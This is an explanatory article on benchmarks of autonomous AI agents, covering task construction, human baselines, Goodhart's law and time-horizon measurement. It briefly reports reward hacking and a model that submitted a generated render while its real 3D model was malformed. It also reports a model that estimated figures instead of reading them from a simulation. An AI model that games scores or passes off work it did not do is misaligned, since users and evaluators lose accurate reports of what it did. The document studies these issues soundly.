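# Benchmarks of autonomous agent work: where people still outperform AI agents, and why the tests are hard to keep from being gamed

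## What an agent benchmark is and what "humans do better" means

An agent benchmark tests whether an AI system can carry out work at a computer, rather than answer questions about it. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly uses tools and observes the results until it ends the task or runs out of budget. The work may be a two-minute change to a spreadsheet or a freelance commission that took a professional several days. Universities, AI companies and non-profit organisations publish these tests, often with a score for people beside the scores for agents. People now commonly use the gap between the two as a rough measure of how close AI is to doing human jobs. Humans still do better on many of these tests, though the gap has narrowed quickly since 2025 and has closed on some well-defined tasks.

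*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) surveys 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. To be included, a benchmark had to have the system alternate between observing and acting in an interactive environment, such as a browser or a desktop. At least some of its tasks also had to correspond to real work activities.

### One task from brief to score

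The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI test agents on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 projects, mostly freelance commissions. In one project, a client wants a bathroom redesigned and supplies twelve files containing a scanned cadastral plan (an official property drawing), site photographs and measurements. The client expects a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture options, and photorealistic renders (computer-generated pictures) of the finished room. A paid professional once did this job. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows what several recent models produced for this project.

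A task suite is a fixed set of tasks with starting files, an environment and a scoring rule. Each project in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The agent receives only the brief and the input files.

The environment is where the agent works. For the bathroom job, it is a complete Linux desktop on a virtual machine, with more than 30 professional programs installed, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D modelling. The testers allow up to 24 hours per project and set a spending cap, which is $50 for most models.

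A model only produces output, so it needs a harness, the software that turns that output into mouse clicks and commands and gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. (Many papers call this a "scaffold".) The testers ran OpenAI's models in Codex CLI and Anthropic's in Claude Code, two products that programmers use every day, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a click or some typing, and the harness carries that out and sends the next screenshot. In this set-up, a second agent also inspects the draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the second has no more objections or the money runs out.

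The deliverable is the work an agent hands in at the end, and a grader decides whether it passes. A grader can be a test program, a rubric, a human judge or an AI judge. Here, a group of trained people compares the agent's files with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The suite's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. On the bathroom job, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking render that came from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. Anthropic's Fable 5 did visibly better on both the plan and the model, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client still wouldn't accept the work. Fable 5's automation rate over the suite was 15.8%, the highest at the time.

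*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early suite of desktop tasks, describes the same arrangement mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process, (S, O, A, T, R). S is the set of states the computer can be in, O the set of observations, and A the set of actions. The transition function T: S × A → S gives the state that follows an action, and the reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] gives the score. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and produces an action a_t. The computer then moves to a new state s_{t+1}, and the agent receives o_{t+1}. The process is "partially observable" because a screenshot shows only some of the state, so a file saved to the wrong folder may not appear on the screen. In OSWorld the loop ends when the agent outputs DONE or FAIL, or when it reaches a step limit (15 in the original experiments), and the agent receives its reward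 only then. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, for instance because they depend on a feature that the software no longer has, and the agent earns credit on them by recognising this and outputting FAIL.

For the bathroom task, R is a group of people who judge the agent's work against a professional's drawings. In OSWorld, R is a script that checks the files and settings the agent leaves behind.

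### Why researchers moved from questions to jobs

Earlier tests of language models consisted largely of questions with known answers, and models were saturating them. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) recounts how models overtook people within a year on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tasks, and how its harder successor lasted only a couple of years. On MMLU, a set of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for experts and 34.5% for people without specialist knowledge.

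Mialon and colleagues thought harder questions were a poor remedy, because what is hard for people may not be hard for a model, especially if the answers were somewhere in its training data. A multiple-choice format makes this difficult to detect, since a model can reason badly and still pick the right option. Long open-ended answers avoid that problem, but fewer and fewer people are competent to mark them. Mialon and colleagues instead proposed tasks that are simple to understand but tedious to carry out, with results that anyone can check.

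Many tests of computer use gave the agent only recordings of someone else using a computer and graded each action against the recording, so an agent that reached the goal by a different route lost marks. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead built working websites and checked whether the agent had achieved the requested result. Grading by outcome allows a task to have many valid solutions and to be nearly as long as a real job.

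Mazeika and colleagues built their suite because it was unclear how much paid work AI models could do, despite the models' rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld

GAIA (2023) falls between the question tests and the job tests. It has 466 questions, each with one short factual answer that takes several steps of searching, reading files or calculating to find. One of the easiest requires the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government health website. WebArena (2023) has 812 tasks on copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a software-development site and a content management system. The tasks include posting a question to the right forum and finding the customer with the most cancellations. OSWorld extended the idea to a whole desktop, with office programs, email, image editing and work that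 moves between applications.

| Test | People tested | Human score | Best agent at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Annotators who checked the questions | 92% | 15% (GPT-4 with plugins) |
| WebArena | Five computer science graduate students, on 170 tasks | 78.24% | 14.41% (GPT-4) |
| OSWorld | Computer science students new to the software | 72.36% | 12.24% (GPT-4) |

The gaps between human and AI scores were enormous, and no plausible correction would have closed them, but the exact figures are less certain than they look. GAIA's human score comes from the same checking process that shaped the test. Annotators answered each new question independently, and the team repaired or removed the questions on which they disagreed, about a third of the total, so a high human score is partly a product of the design. In WebArena, half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving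 it partly done, for example giving a travel distance when the task was to find the travel time. Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own student annotators, who completed 88% of them, about ten points higher than the original figure.

The agents' scores also depended on the set-up. The 15% on GAIA is a generous estimate, since the testers hand-picked GPT-4's plugins for each question. On WebArena, Zhou and colleagues at first instructed the agent to stop if a task seemed impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Deleting the instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

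On OSWorld, agents have since passed the published human score of 72.36%. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release of the original suite. The human score comes from the 2024 version, so the two tests are not identical, and the students who took it had never used the software. It is fair to conclude that agents now do these short tasks more reliably than a computer-literate newcomer, but the students' score can't be used to compare agents with people who use the programs every day.

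The evidence for GAIA is older. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models through common harnesses, ranked Claude Opus 4 first at 64.8%, well short of the 92% that people scored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2%, one question fewer out of 165, and its run cost $122 rather than $666. The comparison covered only two harnesses and much stronger models have appeared since, so 64.8% very probably understates what agents can score today. Higher scores would need careful interpretation, because these 165 questions come from the part of GAIA whose answers have been public since 2023. On WebArena, whether people do better depends on which people are the standard. An agent that scored 80% would beat the five graduate students but not the annotators who reached 88%.

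### Three claims that people confuse

"Humans still do better" can mean that agents score below people, that agents score below a perfect mark, or that agents cannot do the job. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

The weakest form of the claim that humans do better is that agents score below a perfect mark, because people do too. The students tested on OSWorld failed more than a quarter of its tasks, so an agent that fails a quarter has done better than they did. A headline about the tasks an agent got wrong means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specific kinds of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

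A finding that agents score below people depends on which people took the test, and it compares averages, which can hide large differences between types of task. In the original OSWorld results, the students scored between 70% and 75% on every category of task, while the best agent ranged from about 3% on work across several applications to 27% on professional software. People and agents with equal overall scores could therefore have quite different abilities, and an agent that beats people overall may still fail at things that almost anyone can do. The Remote Labor Index has no separate human percentage to compare with the agent's 15.8%, because it uses the professional's deliverable as the pass mark and measures how often the agent's work meets it.

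A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of whether agents can do a job. In the first round of tests on the Remote Labor Index, the instructions told agents not to ask questions, though a freelancer with an ambiguous brief would normally write to the client. Failure under those conditions shows that an agent working alone did not produce acceptable work, but an architect who used the same agent for a first draft might still have finished sooner. The suite also leaves out work that depends on dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work. Mialon and colleagues add that a small difference in error rate can matter more than its size suggests, because a system needs a person watching it even if it goes wrong only 1% of the time, but not if it never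 does.

The underlying problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. OSWorld is good evidence about short operations on a desktop but much weaker evidence about office work in general. The same model that scored 83.5% on OSWorld completed only 20.6% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Benchmarks also cover occupations unevenly. Wang and colleagues found benchmark tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped. They attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and check.

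### Goodhart's law

Even a valid test can lose its value through use. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, described how this happens in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Governments hoped to steer the economy through the money supply, relying on statistical relationships that had held in the past. Goodhart observed that such relationships tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control, because banks and borrowers change their behaviour in response. The usual wording of the idea today comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

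For example, suppose that experienced staff at a call centre solve problems faster, so short calls are a reasonable sign of good service. The manager then pays a bonus for short calls. Staff begin to hang up on callers with difficult problems, so the average call gets shorter but the service gets worse.

Benchmark scores are subject to the same pressure, because developers advertise them and use them to choose between versions of a model. A rising score may reflect greater general ability, closer adaptation to one test, or reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Mialon and colleagues expected their own test, GAIA, to decay as answers leaked into training data and source pages disappeared from the web. "Static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making," they wrote, and they suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year.

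## How real jobs are turned into test tasks

To test an agent on a real job, someone has to choose the job, reduce it to a brief and a set of files, and define a correct result. These choices determine how well the score reflects the agent's ability to do the job itself. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this process in unusual detail for Agents' Last Exam, a suite covering 55 fields of computer-based work. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, released the suite in June 2026.

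### How the Berkeley team makes a task

The team started from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen all 1,016 entries for occupations that people do mainly at a computer, that need expertise and that produce something a grader can check objectively. Merging variants of the same occupation left 117. The team grouped these by type of work into 51 fields and added four for newer kinds of work that the official classification doesn't list. The screening therefore excluded some work that is hard to check before any expert had proposed a task.

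An advisory committee of practitioners recruits specialists in each field. A specialist uploads a past project that typically took days or weeks through a web form. AI tools on the site help complete the proposal until it has a description, input files, the software to use, the expected deliverable and a way to grade it. Reviewers then assess the proposal much like a conference paper, and either accept it or request minor or major revisions.

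Engineers turn an accepted proposal into something an agent can attempt. They install the software on a virtual machine, write the grading program and do a trial run, going back to the expert if a file or an instruction is missing. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is correct, that the grader's tolerances are neither too tight nor too loose, and that the brief contains enough information to finish the job. By June 2026 the collection had 960 workflows in 1,490 versions. The team had published 150 of them, and 323 were still waiting for the last check. The number of versions overstates the variety somewhat, since one machining workflow has 18, each with a different workpiece.

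One of the finished tasks comes from plastics manufacturing, where engineers simulate how molten plastic fills a mould before they settle on the tooling and the process settings. The agent receives the mould's geometry, a file with all the settings and a template listing the numbers to report. It has to run the simulation in a specialist program, and the grader checks whether each number is within 1% of a hidden reference value. Claude Opus 4.7 set the simulation up correctly but estimated some of the numbers instead of reading them from the finished run, and it scored 0.476 out of 1. The task covers a real and tedious part of an engineer's work, but it leaves out using the results to decide whether to change the mould or the settings.

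### The three admission rules

Sun and colleagues admit a task only if it is representative, complex and verifiable.

A representative task matches professional practice, including the software used. For example, architects are expected to use SolidWorks or Rhino rather than AutoCAD to turn a flat blueprint into a 3D model, so a version of this task built around AutoCAD would not be representative.

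A task counts as complex if it produces a complete deliverable and would take an expert substantial time. Applying a colour filter in a video editor doesn't count because it is a single edit. Moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race does, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out frame by frame, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

The verifiability rule excludes the most tasks. For example, "Design an RPG game with monsters" fails because nobody can judge objectively whether the result is correct. Reproducing an existing game in the program RPGMaker XP passes because a grader can play the same moves in both versions and compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the events. Reviewers also reject tasks whose only proposed grading method is asking an AI model whether the result looks right, unless engineers can find something to measure.

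The two game tasks use similar tools. An agent that succeeds at the second has shown that it can operate the software and copy accurately, but game designers are mostly paid for the first, which involves deciding what is worth playing.

### Results on Agents' Last Exam

The published tasks fall into three tiers. Near-Term contains tasks that current agents can partly do, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and Last-Exam contains the hardest tasks. The table shows full completion, the share of tasks on which the agent meets every requirement, for some of the combinations that Sun and colleagues tested in June 2026. ALE-Claw is a simple harness they adapted from the open-source OpenClaw, and Cursor is a commercial programming tool.

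| Harness and model | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
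| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 13.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Sun and colleagues describe the hardest tier as the tasks on which most agents score 0%, so the zeros there partly follow from how the tier is defined. A score of 2.6% in that tier means one task out of 38. Scores are higher when partial credit is counted. GPT-5.5 in Codex fully completed 38.1% of the Near-Term tasks but earned 64.7% of the available marks on them.

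Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. With the harness fixed, the best and worst models scored 16.8 percentage points apart, while changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 4.9 points and Opus 4.7's by 7.2. Their results for GPT-5.4 fit this conclusion poorly, since it completed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw but 7.2% in Codex. A weak score from a single harness can therefore badly understate a model's ability.

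Sun and colleagues report no human baseline, so these figures don't show how agents compare with people. The contributing expert did the original project, engineers did trial runs to check that everything worked, and the committee reviewed the reference answers. But independent professionals working from the same brief might misread some instructions or miss some tolerances, and without their results it isn't clear how far 24% is below what a competent person would score.

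Scores have risen a good deal since June. On the newest leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro share second place with 43.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. (Snorkel AI is a data company that helps fund the benchmark.) But this version has only 122 public tasks, and they appear to be easier. On the archived leaderboard for the earlier set of 147 tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and Astra 34.2% with the same harnesses. The change of tasks probably accounts for most of the extra five points for Opus and eight for Astra, so the fairest comparison with June's 24.0% is 38.2%. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has no breakdown by tier, so it doesn't show how many of the hardest tasks agents can now do.

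### Tasks that experts invent

For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals wrote new tasks instead of submitting old projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how OpenAI identified 44 occupations with substantial digital work in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, and people and language models reviewed them over several rounds. One task is to prepare a quotation for a prospective client as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The agent gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. Experts took about seven hours on average to complete a task.

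The *APEX-Agents* suite from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help develop and test AI, covers only three occupations but recreates much more of the work setting. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 227 investment analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers about how they spend their time. They then put professionals into teams, gave them roles such as partner or associate, and had them work on a project for five to ten days, with one person playing the customer. The teams sent each other emails, did research, and produced spreadsheets and slide decks. Each project left behind a "world" averaging about 166 files, and the professionals wrote tasks that an agent could solve using those files. The suite has 33 worlds and 480 tasks.

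The agent has to find what it needs among documents that are mostly irrelevant, as a new employee would. In 422 of the 480 tasks, it only has to produce a written reply. In one of the shorter tasks, the agent calculates a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in its annual accounts.

Unlike Sun and colleagues, Vidgen and colleagues also asked experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks to do 96 of them from scratch. About 10% of these had a minor problem in the prompt, the grading criteria or the accompanying data, and the team used what it learned to correct the rest of the suite. The experts took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours. The exercise was meant to check the tasks rather than to produce a human score, but it gives some assurance that a person other than the author can do them.

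### What gets lost on the way

Sun and colleagues argue that earlier test suites gave up realism, breadth or easy checking because it is hard to have all three. Real projects are expensive to collect, each new field needs its own experts, and a film clip and a tax return need different graders. The Remote Labor Index uses real commissions, but it relies on human judges and leans towards work they can assess by looking or listening. GDPval is broad, but its tasks are invented and also need expert judges. APEX-Agents has realistic surroundings and automatic grading but covers only three professions.

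Agents' Last Exam comes closest to combining the three, with real projects from 55 fields and mostly automatic grading. It does this partly by leaving out work without a checkable answer, so it covers many fields but not everything people do in them. Coverage within the fields is also thin. The 122 tasks in version 1.1 include 19 in computing and mathematics, two in law and one in the social sciences.

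The first thing a test task leaves out is the client. In APEX-Agents, someone played the customer while the professionals were building the world, but the agent gets only one message and the files. Task writers have to decide in advance what the client wants, although finding that out can take up much of a consultant's or designer's time. Vidgen and colleagues found in their survey that core professional work took up only 47% of respondents' time, with the rest going to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. They based the tasks on the descriptions of core work, so even a perfect score would cover less than half of the working week.

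The requirements in a test task can't change, because the reference answer is fixed before the agent starts. A real client may see a first draft and realise she wants something else, and a good professional will notice early that this is about to happen.

Test tasks also leave out long-term consequences. In one APEX-Agents world, a company wants a five-year plan for expanding into foreign markets. A grader can check a figure in the plan immediately, but finding out whether the advice was good would take years. Agents' Last Exam stops each run after five hours and grades whatever files are there, so an agent may get full marks for a correct spreadsheet that nobody else can maintain.

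Finally, competent people disagree about how some work should be done. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor's experts audited the suite so that every task would have one correct answer. Where a task had been ambiguous, they added the missing preference to an email or another document for the agent to find. This makes the grading fairer, and searching old correspondence for a firm's conventions is realistic. But sometimes no document specifies which method to use, and a professional has to choose one and defend it.

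### Choosing tasks that models fail

Benchmark makers usually want hard tasks, because a suite that most agents pass would soon be saturated. The simplest way to find them is to try tasks on current models and keep the ones the models fail. This makes the gap between people and agents larger than it is on ordinary work, and part of that gap later disappears even if the agents don't improve.

Suppose experts write 100 tasks. An agent always solves 40 of them, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the last 20, so its average score is 60%. People solve 80%, and they do equally well on the tasks the agent finds hard. The experts run the agent once and keep only the tasks it fails, which will be about 20 from the middle group and all 20 that it never solves. The agent has scored zero on these 40 tasks and people still score 80%, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 80. If the experts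 run the same agent again, it will solve about ten of the 40 by luck, and its score will rise to 25%. A different model that is no better overall may score higher still, because its weaknesses will be somewhat different and the experts did not pick the tasks that it fails.

Vidgen and colleagues let the professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks see outputs from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and revise the tasks to make them harder. When the team then tested eight models, these three scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. The two highest scorers were Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) and GPT-5.2 (23.0%), whose outputs the writers had not seen. The revisions may have made the tasks especially hard for the three models, which could explain why Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. But Flash also used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as Pro, and GPT-5.2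 is newer than GPT-5. Grok 4 scored only 15.2%, even though the writers had not seen its outputs either.

The results also show that many tasks belong to the middle group in the example above. Over eight attempts, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.7% of the tasks at least once but only 13.4% every time. So for nearly a quarter of the tasks, whether a task looked "too hard" for the model would have depended on which run the writer saw.

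By September 2026, the best score on the revised suite was 68.6%, from Claude Fable 5.1. Much of the rise from 24.0% must be real, because chance successes on the original tasks could not have produced so large a change. But the newer suite keeps only 80 tasks per profession, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that clearer tasks raised scores overall. Nobody has separated the contributions of better models, clearer tasks and the fading effect of selection, so the rise is a poor measure of how quickly agents are improving at professional work. Brand and Burnham also noted that it was unclear how far the search for difficulty had made the original tasks unrepresentative of actual work.

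### From tasks to occupations

Even a fair sample of tasks might be poor evidence of whether agents can automate whole jobs. Brand and Burnham argued this in February 2026 about GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. In all three, the agent gets one set of instructions and returns one set of results, with no conversation in between. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also include exactly the information the task requires, whereas an office worker has to find it among several systems while doing other things. All three separate the task from the company's policies and strategy. Brand and Burnham concluded that very high scores would mean that people will do these jobs differently, but not that agents could take over the jobs from start to finish. People would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as has happened in programming with coding agents.

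The argument is weaker for freelance projects, which Brand and Burnham concede naturally come with less context, so a self-contained brief is fairly realistic there. The argument rules out reading a score as the share of an occupation that agents can perform. When Brand and Burnham wrote, the best agents scored 74% on GDPval, about 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, and it makes little sense to treat these as estimates of the same quantity. The argument doesn't show that employment is safe wherever agents can't do the entire job, since a firm whose staff delegate most of their tasks may need fewer staff.

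The survey of 43 benchmarks by Wang and colleagues suggests that most agent tests, not just these three, leave out conversation with other people. They sorted tasks by occupation and by skill, and found that getting information and working with computers were the dominant skills. Weighted by their importance in each occupation, these account for 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment. Interaction with others, which is part of nearly every job, hardly appeared. They also estimate that 70% of legal work is digital, but only 0.3% of the benchmark examples involved legal work. A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 examples, which is good enough to establish imbalances this large. Wang and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks cover neglected occupations and skills, combine the two realistically, and grade intermediate steps as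 well as final results.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarises a review in which 42 researchers examined 445 language-model benchmarks. Around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure an abstract quality such as reasoning without defining it clearly, and only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. The reviewers recommend defining the ability, testing it on a representative sample of tasks and reporting uncertainty.

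The review covers language-model tests in general, and the suites here do better on some points. Vidgen and colleagues, for example, published confidence intervals and found no statistically significant difference between their top two models. On version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, the leader's 45.9% corresponds to 56 of the 122 tasks and the runners-up's 43.4% to 53. If those tasks are a random sample of similar work, each score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the scores are too close to rank the top few models reliably.

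The makers of these suites have a reasonable reply. Bennett and colleagues say that developers should maintain benchmarks as they maintain software, finding faults in use and correcting them, and their audits show that they are willing to do this even though it makes new scores less comparable with older ones. Sun and colleagues argue that tests influence what researchers work on as well as measuring their progress. Once a field has a widely used test with checkable answers, progress tends to speed up, as it did in computer vision after the image collection ImageNet appeared. On that view, an imperfect test of legal or engineering work is much better than none, because without one developers will keep improving what they can already measure, mainly programming.

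Sun and colleagues go further and claim that an agent that passes their exam would be ready for sustained work in the profession. They built the suite because agents had done very well on earlier benchmarks without a comparable effect on the economy, which is also a reason to doubt their claim. They note that GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but completed only 24.0% of theirs. Success on their suite may likewise not carry over to a law firm or a factory, and only results from actual workplaces could show that it does.

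## How people and agents are compared on the same task

Agents' Last Exam has no human baseline. Comparing agents with professionals requires giving both the same tasks. The result depends on the people's experience, pay, tools and time limit, and on how the testers count failed attempts. Testers who make different choices about these can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

### What a human baseline needs

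METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, hires professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, tested accountants, and *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compares their scores with those of AI models. ARC Prize, a foundation that develops tests of general intelligence, recruited members of the public to play the puzzle games in its ARC-AGI-3 suite, where players must work out the rules themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares these players with the model.

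| | METR | Barton | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Software, machine-learning and security professionals, about 5 years' relevant experience | 12 licensed accountants, about 5.5 years' experience | About 500 members of the public |
| Conditions | Usually the agent's own instructions and tools; work as fast as possible | No AI and no colleagues to ask | No code interpreter or scratch pad; $115 for 90 minutes, plus $5 per completed game |
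| Human figure | Typical time of the successful attempts | Average score | Median number of actions among players who completed the level |

METR's contractors are skilled in their field but new to the project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would need less time, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) mentions an estimate that the difference is up to tenfold. An agent that does as well as the contractors may still do much worse than the person who normally does the job.

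ARC Prize compares people and agents by the number of actions they need, but it paid players a bonus for finishing games, not for using fewer actions. Some players may therefore have pressed buttons freely when they could have stopped to think. The comparison is still reasonably fair because nobody tells the models how they are scored either, as OpenAI notes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

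Tools also affect the comparison. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined work of the model and its tools, because the human players had no comparable tools.

METR estimates how long a task takes people from the geometric mean of the successful times, which leaves out failed attempts and can make the estimate too low. Suppose one programmer finishes a task in an hour, another takes four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR's estimate would be √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Counting the third programmer's eight hours as a completion time would raise it to the cube root of 1 × 4 × 8, or about 3.2 hours, and even that would be too low because she hadn't finished.

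*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's results for AI models by 28–47%. Leaving out the failures thus makes agents look somewhat less capable than they are. Mercor's study counts the accountants' failures against them, which makes the agents look better by comparison.

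ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of its games means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. An agent that scored 60% would be well below ARC Prize's 100% but comfortably above the average tester.

### Twelve accountants

A human baseline can be very low. In Mercor's October 2026 study, accountants worked through four month-end closes, the routine in which a company checks and finalises its accounts for the month. They searched the company's files for the right numbers, did the calculations and handed in a table of results. Their scores averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

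Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left nothing for a human partner to improve. The models overtook people quickly on this kind of work. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69% later that year. Some cheaper models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the accountants.

The accountants did badly partly because of how Mercor built the tasks. These were simplified versions of tasks that experts had written for its APEX-Accounting benchmark to make AI models fail. They contained realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that built on each other, so missing one number could lose most of the score. For instance, someone who gets each of ten linked steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time. The task authors had predicted an average of 30% for a junior accountant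 and 55% for a mid-level one, so a score of 37% did not surprise them.

Twelve people are too few to establish an exact average for the profession, but chance can't explain a gap between 37% and 100%. The study is good evidence that agents can now search files and follow detailed accounting instructions more reliably than qualified people working alone, but poor evidence about accountants' jobs as a whole. Barton points out that the participants had no colleagues to ask, no history with the company and no contact with clients. The study also can't show how many of the mistakes an ordinary office would have caught before the books closed.

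The scoring also affects the cost comparison. Barton estimates that Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each grading criterion it met and the accountants $10.35, about 49 times as much. But accountants are paid for their time even when they miss a criterion, so low scores raise their cost per criterion met. If they had met every criterion in the same number of hours, that cost would have been closer to $3.80, still roughly 18 times the model's.

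Mercor sells evaluation data and experts' services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in how these results are read. Barton concludes that the most advanced benchmarks should turn to work that was previously impossible or too expensive for people, which would create demand for the kind of tasks Mercor sells. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the scores, and Barton is open about what the tasks left out. But a replication by someone without a commercial interest, using tasks that weren't designed to make models fail, would be more convincing.

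### Measuring tasks in human time

Percentages from different suites are hard to compare, because a score of 50% on easy tasks may show less ability than 10% on hard ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes a common unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at in half of its attempts. One long task, described in a review on emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by moving the work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

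METR first estimates how long each task takes people. It then gives the agent six separate runs at every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by exp(b).

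Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Four hours is three doublings of 30 minutes, and the natural log of 80-to-20 odds is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the slope b is 1.39 / 3, or about 0.46. An eight-hour task is one doubling above the 50% horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(0.46)), or about 39%. Its chance is about 72% on a one-hour task and about 20% on a 32-hour task.

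If the same curve held at the extremes, the model's 99% horizon would be about 15 seconds. Horizons at such high reliability would matter a great deal to an employer, but METR doesn't publish them. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate on individual tasks near its horizon can also be far from 50%. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the horizon it first estimated for GPT-5, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kind of task she has can therefore predict the outcome much better than she could from the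 horizon alone.

### How long the horizons are now

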